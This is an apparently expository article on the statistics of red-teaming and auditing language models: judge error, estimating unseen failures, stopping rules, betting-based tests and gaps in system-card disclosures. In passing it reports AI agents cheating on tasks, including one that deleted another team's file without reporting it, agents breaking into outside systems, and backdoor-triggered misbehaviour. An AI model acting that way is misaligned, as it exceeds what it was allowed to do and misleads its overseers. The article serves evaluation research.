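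Wan and colleagues found a case where such errors didn't cancel out. Human labels gave similar success rates for one attack on two models, 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier put Llama-2's rate 2.5 percentage points above Llama-3's, while OpenAI Moderation put it 4.2 points below. The HarmBench classifier had missed 14 Llama-3 responses to requests for misinformation, and OpenAI Moderation had flagged 32 Llama-3 refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The HarmBench gap could be due to chance, but a team that relied on that classifier would also have missed most of the misinformation failures.

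Definitions of harm differ as well. Some judges assess whether the model did what the user requested, and others assess whether the response could cause harm. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly successful attacks as successes. Only five of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. With one judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. Large differences between attacks are safer to report. All eight judges found one attack far more successful than another, with gaps ranging from 58 to 91 percentage points.

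### What inexact matching did to a known count

Red teams rarely know how many failures a system has, so they can't tell how far a poor rule for grouping failures has misled them. Deciding whether two testers have found the same failure is much like deciding whether two log records describe the same action. Theodoro estimated how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from its logs and could check the estimate against the true number.

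In tests with simulated losses, Theodoro first matched records by what each action had done. For infrastructure tasks, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in only 40.1% of runs, compared with 94.6% with exact identifiers. For back-office tasks, the figures were 89.3% and 94.8%. Matching by effect had mistakenly paired different actions that had the same effect, which made the logs seem to depend on each other, and nothing in the output revealed the error.

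Inexact matching did no harm in a later test on a live system, where few actions were alike. Even with exact identifiers, the interval contained the true number in only 9.4% of runs when Theodoro duplicated 5% of the lines in all three logs.

The same mistake can affect the comparison of two red teams that found 12 and 10 failures, with six in common. The estimated total is then 20 failures. If two of the six matches are wrong because the teams reached the same harm through different weaknesses, the overlap is four and the estimate should be 30.

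### Making the estimates harder to distort

One option is to fix the grouping rule before testing, so nobody can choose between totals of 16 and 58 after seeing the data. Theodoro set the criteria in advance and required the interval to be right at least 90% of the time. Matching by effect passed for back-office tasks with one set of simulated losses, but narrowly failed across 30 sets. So a rule fixed in advance can still be wrong, and may need more than one test.

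Testers can also report results under several rules. If the limit on the missing mass is 0.5%, the team should continue testing under the original grouping or if the two doubletons are split, but should stop if the five singletons are false alarms. Checking the singletons is therefore more urgent than deciding whether to split the doubletons. Yang, Huang and colleagues label unclear responses "disputed". A red team could do the same and calculate the estimates with and without those responses.

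Checking eight singletons means reading eight saved responses again, not sending the queries again. Chiu and Chao offer a statistical alternative for larger samples, which estimates the true number of singletons from failures seen two, three and four times:

f₁ ≈ 4f₂²/(3f₃) − f₂f₃/(2f₄)

For the campaign, this gives an estimate of about 6.7 singletons instead of eight. If one more failure had appeared four times, the estimate would be 8.7, so counts this small can't show whether any singletons are the judge's errors. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* applied the method to insect DNA and had to adjust it because sparse data could produce negative results.

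Discarding every singleton would be worse. *Divergence thresholds and divergent biodiversity estimates*, a study of plankton, found that keeping singletons created extra entries for species already identified but also revealed a few species that the researchers would otherwise have missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each harmful request before counting a success. That makes a success rate more reliable, but a red team that required two responses for every distinct failure would have no singletons left.

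Another reply is to rely on the missing mass instead of the total. Splitting the two doubletons raises the estimated number of unseen failures from 8 to 36, but the missing mass only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Removing the false alarms lowers the estimated number of unseen failures from 8 to about 1, and the missing mass from 0.8% to 0.3%. The missing mass is less sensitive because its formula doesn't square the number of singletons, but it can still be wrong by a factor of two or three.

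Testers can also weight failures by severity. Wei and colleagues report how severe the failures are, the number of distinct failures, and the false alarm rate from an expert audit. Testers can weight the missing mass in a similar way. They divide the total value of the singletons by the number of queries to estimate the expected value of the next query's discoveries.

Suppose seven of the eight singletons are worth $50 each and one is worth $5,000. The next query is then worth about $5.35, well above its $2 cost. Splitting two minor doubletons into four separate failures raises this only to $5.55. But if the serious singleton is a false alarm, the next query is worth only $0.35 and the team should stop, so the team should check the response behind that singleton first.

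## Whether the statistics survive testers who adapt and stop when they choose

Checking every singleton would still leave two problems. Most of the estimates so far assume that testers draw their queries independently from one source and decide beforehand how many to send. But red teamers usually choose each query based on the last one, and they stop when the results look good enough or the money runs out. These two habits cause different errors, which need different remedies.

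### How learning hides what is missing

The best measurements of the error from learning come from fuzzing. A fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, called seeds, and changes them at random. A blackbox fuzzer keeps the same seeds throughout, while a greybox fuzzer, such as AFL, adds any input that reaches new code. Each addition changes what the fuzzer is likely to try next, so a bug it was very unlikely to find at the start can become quite likely later. The Good–Turing estimate assumes that these probabilities never change. Researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias.

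Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzers substantially underestimate the risk of a greybox campaign. An engineer who stops when such an estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

Suppose the testers in the 1,000-query campaign used familiar attacks for the first 800 queries, then discovered a new kind and used it for the last 200, which produced six of the eight singletons. The usual estimate of the missing mass is 8/1,000, or 0.8%, but the next query will be of the new kind, for which the estimate is 6/200, or 3%. A team that applied a 1% limit to the usual estimate would stop just as its search had become more productive.

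The 0.8% estimate can also be too high. If the testers had instead settled on one reliable trick, as Tava's trained attacker tended to, most of the singletons would date from early in the campaign. The chance that the next query reveals a new failure would then be below 0.8%, although the system would still have the failures that the earlier attacks might have found.

### Corrections from fuzzing

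Böhme and colleagues again use the chance of reaching new code as an upper limit on the chance of a new bug, and offer two new classes of estimator for it. Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, calls these "reset" and "mean local" estimators and reports tests with LibFuzzer, a widely used greybox fuzzer. The mean local version of Good–Turing almost never gave an estimate that was too low. Liyanage admits that these corrections rest on strong intuitions and lack full statistical justification.

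The bias also shrinks as a campaign goes on. Böhme had noticed this in the AFL run on libjpeg-turbo, and the 2021 analysis proves it under assumptions that Liyanage considers realistic. A fuzzer that rarely finds new code rarely adds a seed, so its inputs come from nearly the same distribution as before. A human red team can rely on this less, because one new idea can completely change its queries after a long period without new findings.

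Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, explain a later correction in more detail:

1. Take a stretch of the campaign that leaves out the earliest part. With the setting in one of their examples, a stretch ending at the 1,000th record starts at about the 125th.
2. Shuffle the order of the records in that stretch, which imitates a blackbox campaign with the same overall results.
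3. Estimate the rate of new discoveries from the singletons and doubletons in the shuffled records.
4. Repeat this for many stretches, plot the estimates against time on logarithmic axes, and extend a straight line through them.

A longer stretch provides more data but includes more of the bias. In tests on five programs, with thirty week-long campaigns for each, the method's error was at least ten times smaller for four of the programs than that of a standard ecological formula that ignores the bias. Its predictions of when discovery would slow to a chosen rate were significantly better for three of the five.

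A red team could do something similar by recording which method produced each query and estimating the missing mass separately for each method. But a fuzzer runs millions of inputs, while a campaign with eight singletons has very few to divide among methods. In the example above, the 3% estimate is based on six failures, and its standard error is about 1.2 percentage points by a standard approximation.

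### Stopping when the result looks good

Adaptive bias would disappear if testers drew every query at random from a fixed pool, but a tester who watches the results could still stop when they happen to be misleading.

Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a chatbot fails on fewer than 1% of queries. Running 299 queries without a failure is enough. If one query fails, the developer could continue to 473 queries, because one failure in 473 also puts the upper limit on the failure rate just below 1%. Two failures are acceptable in 628 queries and three in 773. Each of these tests is valid if the developer chooses it in advance, but switching to a longer one after seeing a failure gives an unsafe chatbot another chance to pass.

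If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chatbot has about a 5% chance of passing at 299 queries and about an 11% chance of passing at one of the four points. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who checks an ordinary significance test continuously and never gives up is certain to get the desired result eventually, even if the claim is false.

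Rules based on the missing mass have the same weakness. A team that checks f₁/n after every query and stops the first time it falls below 0.5% tends to stop when the number of singletons is low by chance.

Littlewood and Wright's rules for retesting reactor software avoid this problem because they address a different question, which is what someone should conclude from the results if they start by assuming that all failure rates are equally likely. The answer should be the same whatever made the testers stop. People who don't accept that assumption need a guarantee that holds without it.

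### Testing by betting

One such guarantee comes from imagining that the tester bets against the claim under test, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. Here the null is that the chatbot fails on at least 1% of queries. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and updates it after every query:

- after a pass, multiply the stake by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008
- after a failure, multiply it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2

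The top numbers are the chances of a pass and a failure if the true rate is 0.2%, which is the tester's guess. The bottom numbers are the chances if the rate is 1%. At exactly 1%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is:

0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1

At any higher rate, the tester loses money on average. The tester rejects the null if the stake reaches $20, since a stake that large would be unlikely if the null were true.

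The 20 corresponds to 95% confidence. Suppose a tester in a fair or losing game had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. By stopping there each time, the tester would finish with more than $1 on average, which no strategy can achieve in such a game. The chance of ever reaching $20 when the null is true is therefore at most 5%. This is Ville's inequality, and the running stake is an e-process. The tester can check the stake after every query and stop for any reason without weakening the guarantee.

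It takes ln 20/ln(0.998/0.99) clean queries, which rounds up to 373. A failure divides the stake by five, and restoring it takes about 200 clean queries.

| Failures so far | Queries needed if fixed in advance | Queries needed with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |
| 3 | 773 | 976 |

Being able to stop at any time therefore requires 74 extra queries if none fail. A bolder tester could multiply the stake by 1/0.99 after each pass and by zero after a failure. The stake would then reach $20 after 299 queries without a failure, the same number as the fixed test, but it could never recover from a single failure.

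The length of the test also depends on the guess. If the chatbot fails on 0.2% of queries, as guessed, the test takes about 620 queries on average. If the true rate is about 0.5%, the losses from failures cancel the gains from passes, so the test may run for a very long time even though the rate is half the limit.

A tester whose budget runs out after 200 clean queries has a stake of about $5. If the true failure rate were at least 1%, the chance of the stake ever reaching $5 would be at most 1 in 5, which is some evidence against the null but not enough to reject it. Another team can later continue from $5 on the same version of the chatbot. *Deadline-Valid Replay* used such a bet to compare ways of running language models under time limits, and it also ended without enough evidence to reject the null. Its largest final stake was 3.675, which depended on only three of 120 prompts.

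In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) used betting to check whether a model had changed since an earlier evaluation. They sent the same prompts to both versions in batches and scored the toxicity of the responses. For each new batch, a small neural network trained on the earlier ones bet that the two sets of scores would differ. The researchers tried the test on three open models and on copies they had trained to be less safe. With up to 2,000 prompts, it detected even the least altered copies of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect the more heavily altered ones. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

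### What the bet means when queries depend on earlier responses

The 1% failure rate in the null hypothesis has a clear meaning if every query comes from the same pool, but adaptive queries don't share a single failure rate.

The bet remains fair if the null refers to each query's own chance of failure. For example, the null could be that, at every step, the next query has at least a 1% chance of failing, given everything the testers have seen. Rejecting this null shows only that some query had less than a 1% chance of failing, which nobody doubted.

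With the fixed multipliers above, a tester whose stake reaches $20 can make the slightly stronger claim, with 95% confidence, that the queries actually sent had a mean failure chance below 1%. If a query has a chance pₜ of failing, its average multiplier is 1 + 0.808 × (0.01 − pₜ). The product of these average multipliers can't exceed 1 when the mean failure chance over the queries sent so far is at least 1%. The stake therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being at $20 while that mean is 1% or more.

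This claim depends on the tester's choices as much as on the chatbot. Someone who asks for 373 cake recipes will reach $20 without learning how the chatbot answers questions about poisons. Betting solves the problem of when to stop, but it doesn't make the tester's queries representative of anyone else's.

### The model's hypothesis and the auditor's

Zhou and colleagues deal with this by changing the claims they test. Their audits are small because practitioners often check only 10 to 50 cases when a person has to grade each answer. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of use (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score falls below a threshold. They test two opposing null hypotheses.

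| | Model's null | Auditor's null |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No failure mode exists | Within a budget of m cases, the auditor's strategy will settle on a failure mode |
| Evidence against it | Wrong answers | Correct answers from case m onward |
| Meaning if rejected | The system has a failure mode | The system has passed this audit |

For each case, the auditor chooses a group, draws an input from it at random and bets on the result. If the null hypothesis is true, every group the auditor may choose meets the threshold, so no way of choosing groups can make the bets profitable on average. The auditor can therefore choose groups adaptively without invalidating a rejection of the null.

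If the threshold is 85% correct and the auditor bets that the accuracy in a group is only 70%, each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.30/0.15, or 2, and each correct one by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. Five wrong answers in a row take the stake from $1 to $32. If the system answers half of the group correctly, the auditor needs about 12 cases on average to reach $20, which is why such small audits can produce statistically sound evidence of a problem.

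Passing a system takes longer than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, no valid test can have more than a 5% chance of passing a system that deserves to pass, because two auditors could choose the same groups until then and one could still find a failure mode at the last moment. From case m on, each correct answer can multiply the stake by at most 1/0.85, so reaching $20 takes at least 19 correct answers. With a budget of m = 40, a system can't pass before case 58, so an audit of 10 to 50 cases can fail it but can't pass it.

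The two null hypotheses can't both be true, so the auditor can run both tests at once without a stricter threshold. Both are false when the system has a failure mode that the auditor's strategy misses. The system then passes the audit and the statistics are correct, but a reader who takes the result as proof of safety is wrong.

### Science questions and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on 448 difficult science questions, with at most 250 cases per audit. They simulated the system's answers so they knew where the weakness was. In most versions, chemistry was below the 85% threshold while biology and physics met it. They ran each version 100 times.

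The adaptive auditor retrained a group of small neural networks after every answer to predict which questions the system would get wrong. It found the weakness much more often than sampling methods fixed in advance, which frequently passed the flawed systems. An auditor who already knew the weakness's location needed only about 15 to 25 cases. When there was no weakness, all the methods usually passed the system, but the adaptive ones took longer because they kept finding the hardest questions.

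The most successful version of the bet also updated the estimated failure rate as results came in and divided the stake among many possible starting points. An auditor who is still learning loses most early bets, so it helps to keep some money for later.

The second experiment used real errors from a language model that had extracted 28 categories of information about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall but only 58% in the worst category, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. The auditor saw only the text and a description of each category, and it learned to concentrate on the weak ones. The same version of the bet again found the problem most often and with the fewest cases, except for an auditor told in advance which categories were weak.

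These failure modes are far more common than the harms that red teams usually look for. Suppose a chatbot always fails on 0.5% of queries and never on the rest. Even if a group making up 5% of use contained every failure, the chatbot would score 90% on that group, so it would have no failure mode at a threshold of 85%.

A red teamer who went straight to the failing prompts would see five failures in a row and wrongly reject the null hypothesis for the model, though the failures would still be worth fixing. The bet is fair only if the auditor draws cases at random from a large enough group, but red teamers usually write their own cases. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a failure mode found with generated cases may occur less often in use than their definition of a failure mode requires, and that an audit that finds none describes only how the system behaves on the kind of cases the generator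 produces.

### Savings on ordinary evaluations

The same methods can reduce the number of items needed for ordinary benchmarks, because testers can stop as soon as a score is precise enough. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) warn in *CELEUS* that existing methods for stopping early repeatedly update a 95% interval and use it to decide when to stop, so its actual coverage may not be 95%. Their program uses e-processes instead. It selects the items whose results are most uncertain and uses approximations for the items it hasn't evaluated. It reached the same precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated items than the methods they compared it with.

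Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* uses a Bayesian method that keeps sampling the items whose results are still uncertain. In an evaluation planned as 200 items with ten attempts each, it cut the number of trials by 57–97%. The method was more conservative with weak models, for which rare successes matter most.

These savings apply to estimating an average score on a known set of items. They don't reduce the number of clean queries needed to rule out a failure rate, because no bet can reach $20 on passes alone before a fixed test would finish.

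Early stopping saves queries when a system fails often. A tester can bet against the claim that the failure rate is at most 1% by guessing that it is 5%. Each failure then multiplies the stake by 5, and each pass multiplies it by about 0.96. Two failures in the first seven queries are enough to reject the claim.

### Whether an adaptive search can show absence

Zhou and colleagues prove that passing the audit can certify the whole system if the auditor's strategy is asymptotically consistent, meaning that it will eventually settle on a failure mode whenever one exists. The result holds as the budget m grows without limit, so it doesn't give a value of m at which a real strategy becomes good enough. Zhou and colleagues also warn against claiming that a system is robust when the auditor is weak.

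Testers can meet the condition by sampling at random and learning from the results. But finding a failing group that makes up 1 in 10,000 queries could still take about 30,000 random queries, by the rule of three. An adaptive search can be much faster if earlier responses contain clues about where the failures are. Adapting doesn't help when there are no clues, as with a model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase.

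All these guarantees also assume that the system stays the same during the test. A developer who repairs it halfway through has to start again with $1. And the guarantees don't cover attackers who change their methods after release.

A developer could instead treat the whole campaign as one trial and measure how often the strategy works. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring auditor quality to future work, but a developer could plant a different failure in each of 59 copies of a system and run the strategy on every copy. If it found all 59, the developer could be 95% confident that it finds at least 95% of failures of the kinds planted. The developer would still have to argue that the failures nobody thought to plant are no harder to find.

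## What developers and regulators conclude from finite testing

People outside an AI company can't see how its testers divided their queries or why they stopped, so they usually have to rely on the system card the company publishes with a new model. They can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, a missing mass or a time to failure only if the card includes the necessary numbers.

### Four claims about OpenAI's models

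The table shows four statements that OpenAI made in 2026 about GPT-5.6 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. None of them includes a reason for stopping testing.

| Test | Amount of testing | Result | What a reader also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for universal jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Some found and repaired | Hours since the last repair |
| Instructions hidden in material the agent reads, Astra | 1,810 attacks, up to 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% success rate | Number of scenarios and of distinct failures |
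| Opportunity to cheat on hard hacking tasks, Astra | Given only as percentages | No cheating | Number of independent runs |
| Simulated coding work, Astra | Over 54,000 tasks | About half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol | Number of flags |

OpenAI spent the equivalent of about 80 years on a single GPU searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and planned to keep searching after release. If the whole search had found nothing and the hazard were constant, the upper limit on the rate would be one universal jailbreak per 233,000 GPU hours. But the search did find some. In a later article about preparing Astra for release, OpenAI wrote that it had improved GPT-5.6's safeguards to cover universal jailbreaks that automated red teaming had discovered. The count of hours without a failure restarts after each repair. If the last 60,000 hours were clean, the limit would be one per 20,000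 GPU hours, and it would apply only to that search program.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards as a way to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". What counts as sufficient depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which testing cannot settle no matter how many GPU hours it uses.

The second statement comes from OpenAI's system card for Astra and uses attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The 8.5% is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios, so it doesn't mean that 154 of the 1,810 attacks worked. If every attempt with hidden instructions had the same chance of success, 8.5% within 15 attempts would be about 0.6% per attempt. OpenAI's article also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks for hacking. The remaining 8.5% matches the first figure by coincidence, but it counts single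 requests.

The same hidden-instruction attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is good evidence that Astra resists known attacks better than Sol, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the missing mass because nobody was searching for new attacks.

The card also describes a test that comes closer to measuring attacker effort. Attackers that OpenAI hadn't used in training could adjust their approach over several turns, and Astra passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all n attempts. The pass rate is therefore 1 minus ASR@N. The result applies only up to the largest number of attempts tested. Astra was also tested without its production safeguards, so it should have been easier to break than the product.

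### Zeros without a number of trials

The third statement is the clean result from the test OpenAI built after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI planted second answers to hard hacking problems in systems that Astra wasn't supposed to attack, and Astra never attacked those systems.

The written account doesn't give the number of runs, but OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases in this test. A share that rounds to 0.2% requires at least about 400 cases. If the zero result covers the same cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75% or lower.

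That limit assumes independent runs. If 400 runs covered only 20 problems, and Astra always behaved the same way on a given problem, there would be only 20 independent trials and the limit would be about 14%. OpenAI notes that the test involved only two planted services and provides "limited evidence about other tasks".

Another result in the card shows how easily a measured rate of zero can change between tests. OpenAI tested whether Astra caused unintended harm while using workplace software. Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases without a policy telling it when to ask for approval, and in 0.3% with the policy. Asking for approval is unlikely to cause disruptions, so the difference is probably chance. If the 0.3% was a single case, the test had between about 290 and 400 cases, and finding no disruptions in that many supports an upper limit of only about 1% on the true rate.

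### When a new model counts as safer

The fourth statement compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI simulated Astra's performance on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

The strength of that evidence depends on how many flags there were. A fall from 15 to seven and a fall from 150 to 70 are both 53% reductions. If the two models were equally safe, chance would produce a result at least as favourable to Astra as the first about 7% of the time, but almost never one as favourable as the second. In both cases, only a tiny share of the 54,000 tasks would be flagged.

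Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built.

Showing that one model fails less often than another can require much more data than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is only 22.6%, although if either model failed on none of them, testers could still set a useful upper limit on its failure rate.

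Testers need less data to detect large differences. About 50 independent scenarios per model would usually be enough to show a gap as large as 27.0% versus 8.5%.

### Kaur's audit of nine disclosures

Kaur also reviewed nine reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in them included the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a harm that either occurred or didn't. None of the reports included information on how strongly the trials depended on each other. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it doesn't cover the 2026 system cards.

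A reader who knows the number of failures and the number of tests may still be unable to calculate the failure rate per response. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and counted four failing prompts out of 328, but it did not count how many of the responses were harmful.

The range is narrower if Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful. About half the responses to one of the four flagged prompts were harmful, which means two or three. The other three prompts had between one and five each. The total is then between 5 and 18 of 1,640 responses, or 0.3% to 1.1%. If Anthropic used a different rule, the true rate could be outside that range. Anthropic could have removed this uncertainty by publishing the total number of harmful responses.

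Better reporting would sometimes let developers make stronger claims. Kaur points out that after a run of AdvBench with no failures, a company could say that the odds of an elevated failure rate of 1 in 100 had fallen at least tenfold, which is a stronger claim than any in current system cards.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Outside testers also publish rates that are hard to interpret without the number of trials. In December 2026, Gray Swan opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests. One of its measures is how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished the task without reporting the deletion.

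Among 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate (0.8%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest (62.8%). Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal describes it as a share of scenarios, but 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be a fifth of one scenario.

Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, according to Faisal. If each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs, and a single cheat would give exactly the published rate of 0.8%. The upper limit at 95% confidence for one failure in 125 independent runs is 3.7%, more than four times that rate.

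There were probably more than 125 runs. The tracker gives GPT-6.2 Sol a rate of 1.1%, which isn't possible with 125 equally weighted runs, because one cheat would give 0.8% and two would give 1.6%. If every scenario had three variants, for example, there would be 375 runs, and Astra's 0.8% would mean three cheats, with an upper limit of about 2%.

Faisal quotes a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. One cheat in 140 runs would put the upper limit on Astra's cheating rate between 3% and 4%.

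The models at the two ends of the ranking clearly differ, but the order near the top is less certain. Suppose Astra cheated once in 125 runs and Opus 5.5 cheated five times. If the two models had the same true rate, a gap at least this large in Astra's favor would appear about 11% of the time.

These limits apply to the models' behavior on the 25 scenarios that Gray Swan chose. To generalize to other tasks, a reader would need to treat each scenario as one trial. If Astra cheated in only one of the 25, the upper limit is about 18% for the share of similar scenarios in which it would cheat at least once in five runs.

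The UK AI Security Institute calls the cheating rates it reports lower-bound estimates, because its automated monitor may miss some cases. The Institute estimated how many the monitor missed by checking it against cases of cheating that people had identified. If a monitor catches 80% of cheating and raises no false alarms, a limit of 3.7% on the cheating rate becomes about 4.7%.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data. This protects the results but makes it harder for readers to judge how closely the scenarios resemble real work. Faisal reports that the company pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

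The tracker publishes more complete counts for Gray Swan's newest competition, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times (2.8% of messages). Only 1,179 participants succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. The messages are therefore far from independent, and a limit calculated as if they were 5.7 million independent trials would be much too precise.

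Two more sets of counts would make these results more useful. Readers could draw a survival curve from the number of messages each person sent before first succeeding or giving up, with about 74% of the participants censored. They could also estimate the missing mass from the number of times each weakness appeared.

### What official texts require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate those models, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. It doesn't specify a number of queries, a confidence level or a stopping rule.

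The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. Companies that follow it must run scientifically rigorous evaluations and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The chapter doesn't set a single maximum failure rate for all models, so two companies can follow it and draw different conclusions from the same failure-free test result.

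California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, but it sets no sample size or confidence level.

By August 2026, the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models. It decided not to release the framework publicly (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*), so outsiders can't check whether it contains a statistical standard.

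Kaur examined the work of the UK institute, the evaluator METR and Anthropic, which have begun to build ways of checking AI systems. In Kaur's view, all three pay more attention to whether safety extends beyond the tested prompts than to whether a test is large enough or its prompts resemble real use. Kaur attributes this to the field's lack of shared standards.

The reactor rule that Littlewood and Wright studied sets a failure rate (1 in 1,000 demands) and a confidence level (99%), which together determine how many demands the system must handle without failure. A similar statistical rule for language models would also have to specify where the prompts come from, what counts as one trial and how accurate the judge must be. Otherwise, a developer could meet a requirement for 3,000 queries without failure by sending 3,000 versions of one easy request.

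The rule would also need to cover repeated attempts. A model that fails once in 1,000 queries on average has about a 5% chance of answering 3,000 without a failure. If a developer tested 20 slightly different versions with that failure rate and reported only the best result, the chance that at least one version had no failures would be about 64%. Kaur recommends that developers register their plans and decision criteria before testing, and that independent evaluators check whether the test is adequate for the claim.

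### What a report should contain

Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each kind of harm, most of which a developer already has by the end of a test. For harms that are probably too rare for any feasible benchmark, the developer would state that clean results are inconclusive and name the other evidence it relies on. The template includes upper limits and likelihood ratios but omits singletons and the effort spent before the first failure.

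Every report should identify the version of the system, the safeguards that were active, the source of the queries, the judge's error rates and the stopping rule. The other figures depend on what the reader wants to calculate:

- For an upper limit on the failure rate, the report should give the number of trials and failures in the same unit, the number of responses per prompt, and the correlation among related prompts.
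- For a missing mass, it should give the total number of queries, including harmless ones, the number of distinct failures seen once, twice and so on, and the rule for grouping them. If testers changed methods, it should give separate counts for each method.
- For a time to failure, it should give the effort each campaign took to reach its first failure, the effort spent in each campaign that found none, the testers' skill and tools, and the point at which the developer made any repairs.
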